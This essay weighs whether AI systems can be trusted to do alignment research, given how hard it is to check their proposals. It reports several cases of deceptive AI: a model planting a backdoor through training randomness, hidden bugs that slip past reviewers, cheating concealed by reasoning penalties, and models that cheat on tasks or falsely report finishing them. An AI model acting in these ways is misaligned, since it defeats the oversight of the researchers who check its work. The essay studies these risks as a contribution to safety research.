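In a later post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

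His closest comparison to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours in total reviewing it. Yet separate committees reach the same decision on whether to accept a paper in 77% of cases.

Some of that agreement could be luck, because two committees that each reject most papers will often make the same decision by chance. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. If both chose at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers therefore learn something about a paper's quality for about 1% of the effort of writing it, but a lab would be unwise to rely heavily on one committee's approval. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike limits his claim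 to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

He also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements at home, so many poor ones stay on the market. The exception that matters most for alignment is work designed to deceive the checker. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before someone reviews it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

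Leike was even more cautious in the LessWrong discussion of his first post. He agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He also thought that people without AI help would probably, though not certainly, accept bad proposals from even the first useful systems. But he wrote that "precision matters much more than recall" (recall is another name for the true-positive rate). If a filter rejects too many good proposals, a lab can use more computing power to generate others.

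Pairing a bold generator with a strict filter can work because generating more proposals makes up for the good ones the filter rejects. But generating more can't raise precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, above the limit set by the filter's error rates and the generator's success rate.

### Recognizing a good formulation

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also turns up proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that this problem is much worse in some fields than in others. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognize good work far more easily than they produce it, even without a formal statement to check. He thought alignment was somewhere in the middle.

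Wentworth attributes the difference to "True Names", his term for the robust formulations those fields have of their main concepts. Mathematicians agree exactly on what a prime number is, so they can check a proof about primes. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an honest AI system, so two reviewers could approve a plan for building one while meaning different things by "honest".

But somebody had to find the exact definitions that mathematics and physics now use. Christiano replied that people can recognize such definitions much more easily than they can come up with them. If that also holds in alignment, an AI system could propose a definition of honesty and people could recognize it as a good one. He added that recognizing a good definition can still be hard, even if it is easier than generating one.

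Christiano's reply is a good answer to the claim that a field without exact definitions can't delegate its work, but it doesn't settle how long people need to learn to recognize good proposals. Checking one proposal may be quick, but only because people have already spent years learning what to check. Another participant gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers may have spent ten times as long learning what makes such a system secure as they spent designing AES, and they still couldn't prove it secure.

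### Counting the proposals that look good

Wentworth also made a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals, only a tiny share would actually be good, because being good is a further, complicated requirement.

Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a random promising proposal has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Longer study would rule out many wrong ones. But even if only 2¹⁵⁰ proposals could still convince Christiano after five years of thought, there would be about a quadrillion convincing proposals for each correct one.

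Christiano pointed out that the same argument applies to people. It implies that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment research will be persuasive but wrong, which he considered only partly true. The argument assumes that proposals are random draws from everything that looks good, whereas a careful researcher is trying to work out what is true. Wentworth answered that people can examine their own thinking and, to some extent, explain it to colleagues. An AI system may think so differently from us that faking reasoning we can follow would be easier for it than using such reasoning.

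So the counting argument depends on what the generator is trying to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of a manager who can catch an employee's honest mistakes when reviewing code, but not bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. The review is still useful if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything, but a reviewer may not have such a reason with an AI system.

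Christiano also expected the length of the review to matter. He thinks fooling people is easier than doing good work if they look only briefly, but that good work soon becomes easier if they take a long time and well-informed critics point out flaws.

### Clients who don't know what they need

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares people who delegate the research to a client in a comedy video. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. He doesn't understand that this is impossible, so he can't tell a good expert from one who happily agrees to do it. He might not even notice that the finished job is a failure, and then he would have no reason to fix it and try again.

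A bold generator has a similar problem if it guesses without understanding the obstacles. Wentworth has argued elsewhere that nearly all of a random idea generator's output would fail to meet any of the known constraints. If a workable idea has to get past ten obstacles, and a random idea has an independent 10% chance of getting past each one, then one random idea in ten billion would work.

A reviewer who knew about six of the ten obstacles would accept only one idea in a million, but just one in 10,000 of the accepted ideas would also get past the other four obstacles. A reviewer who knew about nine would accept one idea in a billion, and one in ten of those would work.

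Language models don't guess at random, so they would produce workable ideas more often than these numbers imply. But the reviewer's difficulty remains, because nothing in the process favors ideas that get past an obstacle that neither the model nor the reviewer knows about.

Partial knowledge still helps, and Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to first learn more about its hardest parts. Christiano gave much the same advice in the 2022 discussion, because doing the research helps people learn what to look for in an AI system's work. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post complained that it doesn't address the main hope behind delegation, that people can understand an idea more easily than invent it.

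In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) addresses that hope by looking at ordinary purchases. He claims that if he picked a random object in his home and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and he would have paid to fix. For example, he has often had a sore neck from looking at a badly positioned screen without noticing the awkward angle. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

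Wentworth's critics replied that he had shown that checking is hard, not that it is harder than making the thing. Someone who overlooks a chair's faults is still better off buying it than building one. Wentworth answered that a single property can be enough to make the plan fail if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. This is a strong argument against trusting a finished AI system just because it passed the easy checks. It is a weaker argument against using AI to propose research ideas, because people can keep testing an idea after they decide to pursue it.

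A comment under the same post also weakens Leike's example from computer science, the class NP. NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to check, so its existence is no evidence that choosing an alignment plan is that kind of problem.

### Experiments and arguments

Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks empirical and conceptual alignment research differ in how people can check them. People can test empirical claims by experiment, but they can only think and argue about conceptual ones, at least until they have to make a decision. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

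Suppose an AI system proposes to stop a model from cheating on tasks by penalizing it whenever its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. A judge might approve because the idea sounds sensible, but training a model this way and counting how often it cheats is a better filter. In 2025 Baker and colleagues, whose study Carlsmith cites, found that such training hid the cheating without removing it. If a judge wrongly accepts the idea and the lab tests it, the lab loses a training run but learns from the result. The mistake would be more serious if the lab skipped the test and used the method on a product, because it would lose the model's written reasoning as a useful warning sign of cheating.

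A safety case, which is an argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, is an example of conceptual research. It might depend on the claim that a model that was honest in thousands of tests will stay honest once it could cause a disaster by lying. Nobody can safely test that claim directly before deciding whether to use the system, so the only filter is discussion, perhaps guided by related experiments on weaker models. If people wrongly accept the claim, the lab may not be able to correct the mistake.

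Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging this kind of work, because disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future can last for generations. But philosophers often agree about which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions. Someone who judges papers this way could pick out careful arguments but couldn't guarantee that their conclusions were true.

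Most research mixes conceptual and empirical work. In a LessWrong exchange about his essay, Carlsmith agrees that experimenters also need conceptual thinking, for example to notice which of two measurements better captures what they care about. Ideas can also become testable over time. Some claims about deceptive AI rested on argument alone until models became capable enough for researchers to test them. A lab that can't yet test a bold idea could therefore keep it for later instead of accepting or rejecting it now.

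### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage it. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, are most worried about "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A lack of written criteria doesn't make a task dangerous by itself, because people can sometimes judge reliably without them. For example, they can tell whether a photo shows a bus without being able to define how a bus looks. They may be much worse at judging what an honesty test on one model shows about a more capable model.

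Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate whether the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals. That estimate combines many pieces of research, so it can be wrong even if every piece is sound. They give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people initially see a 20% chance that the new model has secret goals, and each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model has none. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and all ten papers are worthless, and that the results give no evidence about whether it is. The chance of secret goals is then about 1 in 50, roughly 80 times as high.

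Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may miss more mistakes in an AI agent's work than in a person's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce so much work that reviewers may rush. If agents start to invent their own measures of success, one flawed measure could distort all the research that uses it.

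Researchers in other sciences also make mistakes, but they usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether", an idea physicists gave up after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. Alignment researchers can't count on correcting their mistakes this way, because the first clear sign of one might be harm done by a system already in use.

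Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, but the evidence for this is still thin. Their paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. But people caught those failures, and the paper doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research.

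### Random errors and convincing ones

Their point about training for approval matters most for a bold generator. A second reviewer will usually catch a flaw that the first missed because of tiredness or bad luck, but will probably miss one that the first missed because the proposal looked convincing.

Considering more proposals can make a lab more likely to adopt one with a hidden flaw. Suppose 10% of a generator's proposals are sound, and a much smaller share have a hidden flaw but look even better than the sound ones, perhaps because their claims aren't limited by what works. The reviewer recognizes all the other bad proposals, and the lab adopts the best-looking proposal that remains. The table shows how often the lab adopts a sound one.

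| Proposals tried | Hidden flaw in 1 of 10,000 | Hidden flaw in 1 of 1,000 | Hidden flaw in 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |

The main risk with ten proposals is that none is sound, while a lab with 1,000 almost certainly has plenty of sound ones but may adopt a flawed one instead. If one proposal in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, the best number to try is about 45, which gives the lab a 95% chance of choosing a sound one. If training on reviewers' approval makes hidden flaws ten times as common, the best number falls to about 23 and the chance to 73%.

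A lab in this position should prefer fewer proposals, with reasoning that reviewers can follow step by step. If hidden flaws are a tenth as common in clearer proposals, the lab can try ten times as many without raising the risk of adopting a flawed one. The lower rate of flaws may be worth some loss of originality.

All this depends on flawed proposals looking better than sound ones. If they look equally good and the lab picks among them at random, further searching does no harm, and the chance of a sound choice levels off at 99% when one proposal in 1,000 has a hidden flaw. Christiano in effect predicts that long reviews will make sound proposals look better than flawed ones. Wentworth expects even a long review to miss flaws that nobody knows to look for.

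### Using bold ideas without adopting them

A lab can also benefit from bold ideas it never adopts, because an odd proposal can lead a researcher to a better idea even if the proposal is wrong. A language model can supply such proposals at any hour without taking up a colleague's time, and they will at least be related to the problem. A flawed but convincing proposal is less dangerous when used this way, because the lab never acts on the filter's approval alone. The researcher still has to work out the new idea and defend it like any other.

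Wentworth doubts that this would help much, because he thinks alignment research already has plenty of random ideas. Reading 100 ideas would also take ten hours at six minutes each, about how long the researchers in TASTE spent on a proposal. Someone who reads plausible text all day may also start to favor ideas that merely sound right. Still, a mediocre filter is more acceptable here than in a safety case, because its mistakes mostly waste a researcher's time.

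### What evidence would change their minds

Leike, Christiano and Wentworth agree that people can check some properties of AI research and will struggle to check others. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano and Wentworth narrowed their disagreement to whether partial improvements in evaluation help. Christiano believes that every improvement in people's ability to evaluate alignment research makes that research easier to delegate. He summarized the opposing view as saying that evaluation is no easier than generation until people are almost perfect at evaluation, and Wentworth agreed that this sounded like the crux.

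Leike wrote that if reviewers of research papers agreed no more often than chance, it would be evidence that alignment research is hard to automate, contrary to his own view. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed on 53% of pairs before discussing them, which is close to chance. But they were reading short proposals quickly, and a finished paper gives reviewers much more information.

Christiano's prediction would be easy to state as an experiment. Reviewers would get both sound proposals and flawed ones written to persuade, and would have an hour, a day or a month to study them. If reviewers still preferred the flawed ones after a month of criticism from well-informed people, Christiano would have to reconsider. If that preference disappeared within a day, Wentworth's counting argument would matter much less in practice.

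Wentworth says his view is very testable but takes a lot of work to test, because it makes weak claims about many things and each one needs a thorough investigation. If such investigations of randomly chosen household goods rarely found a fault worth fixing, he would have less reason to think buyers overlook so much. A more relevant test would be whether people who couldn't have solved a research problem can pick the right solution from several persuasive ones.

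Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that researchers solved after a model's training cutoff, so that the experimenters know answers the model hasn't seen. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team found nearly all the errors, there would be less reason to fear that flawed research will pass review. But the hidden errors would be limited to kinds that the first team had thought of or the agent could invent, so even finding every error wouldn't rule out the flaw that worries Wentworth most, one that nobody involved knows to look for.
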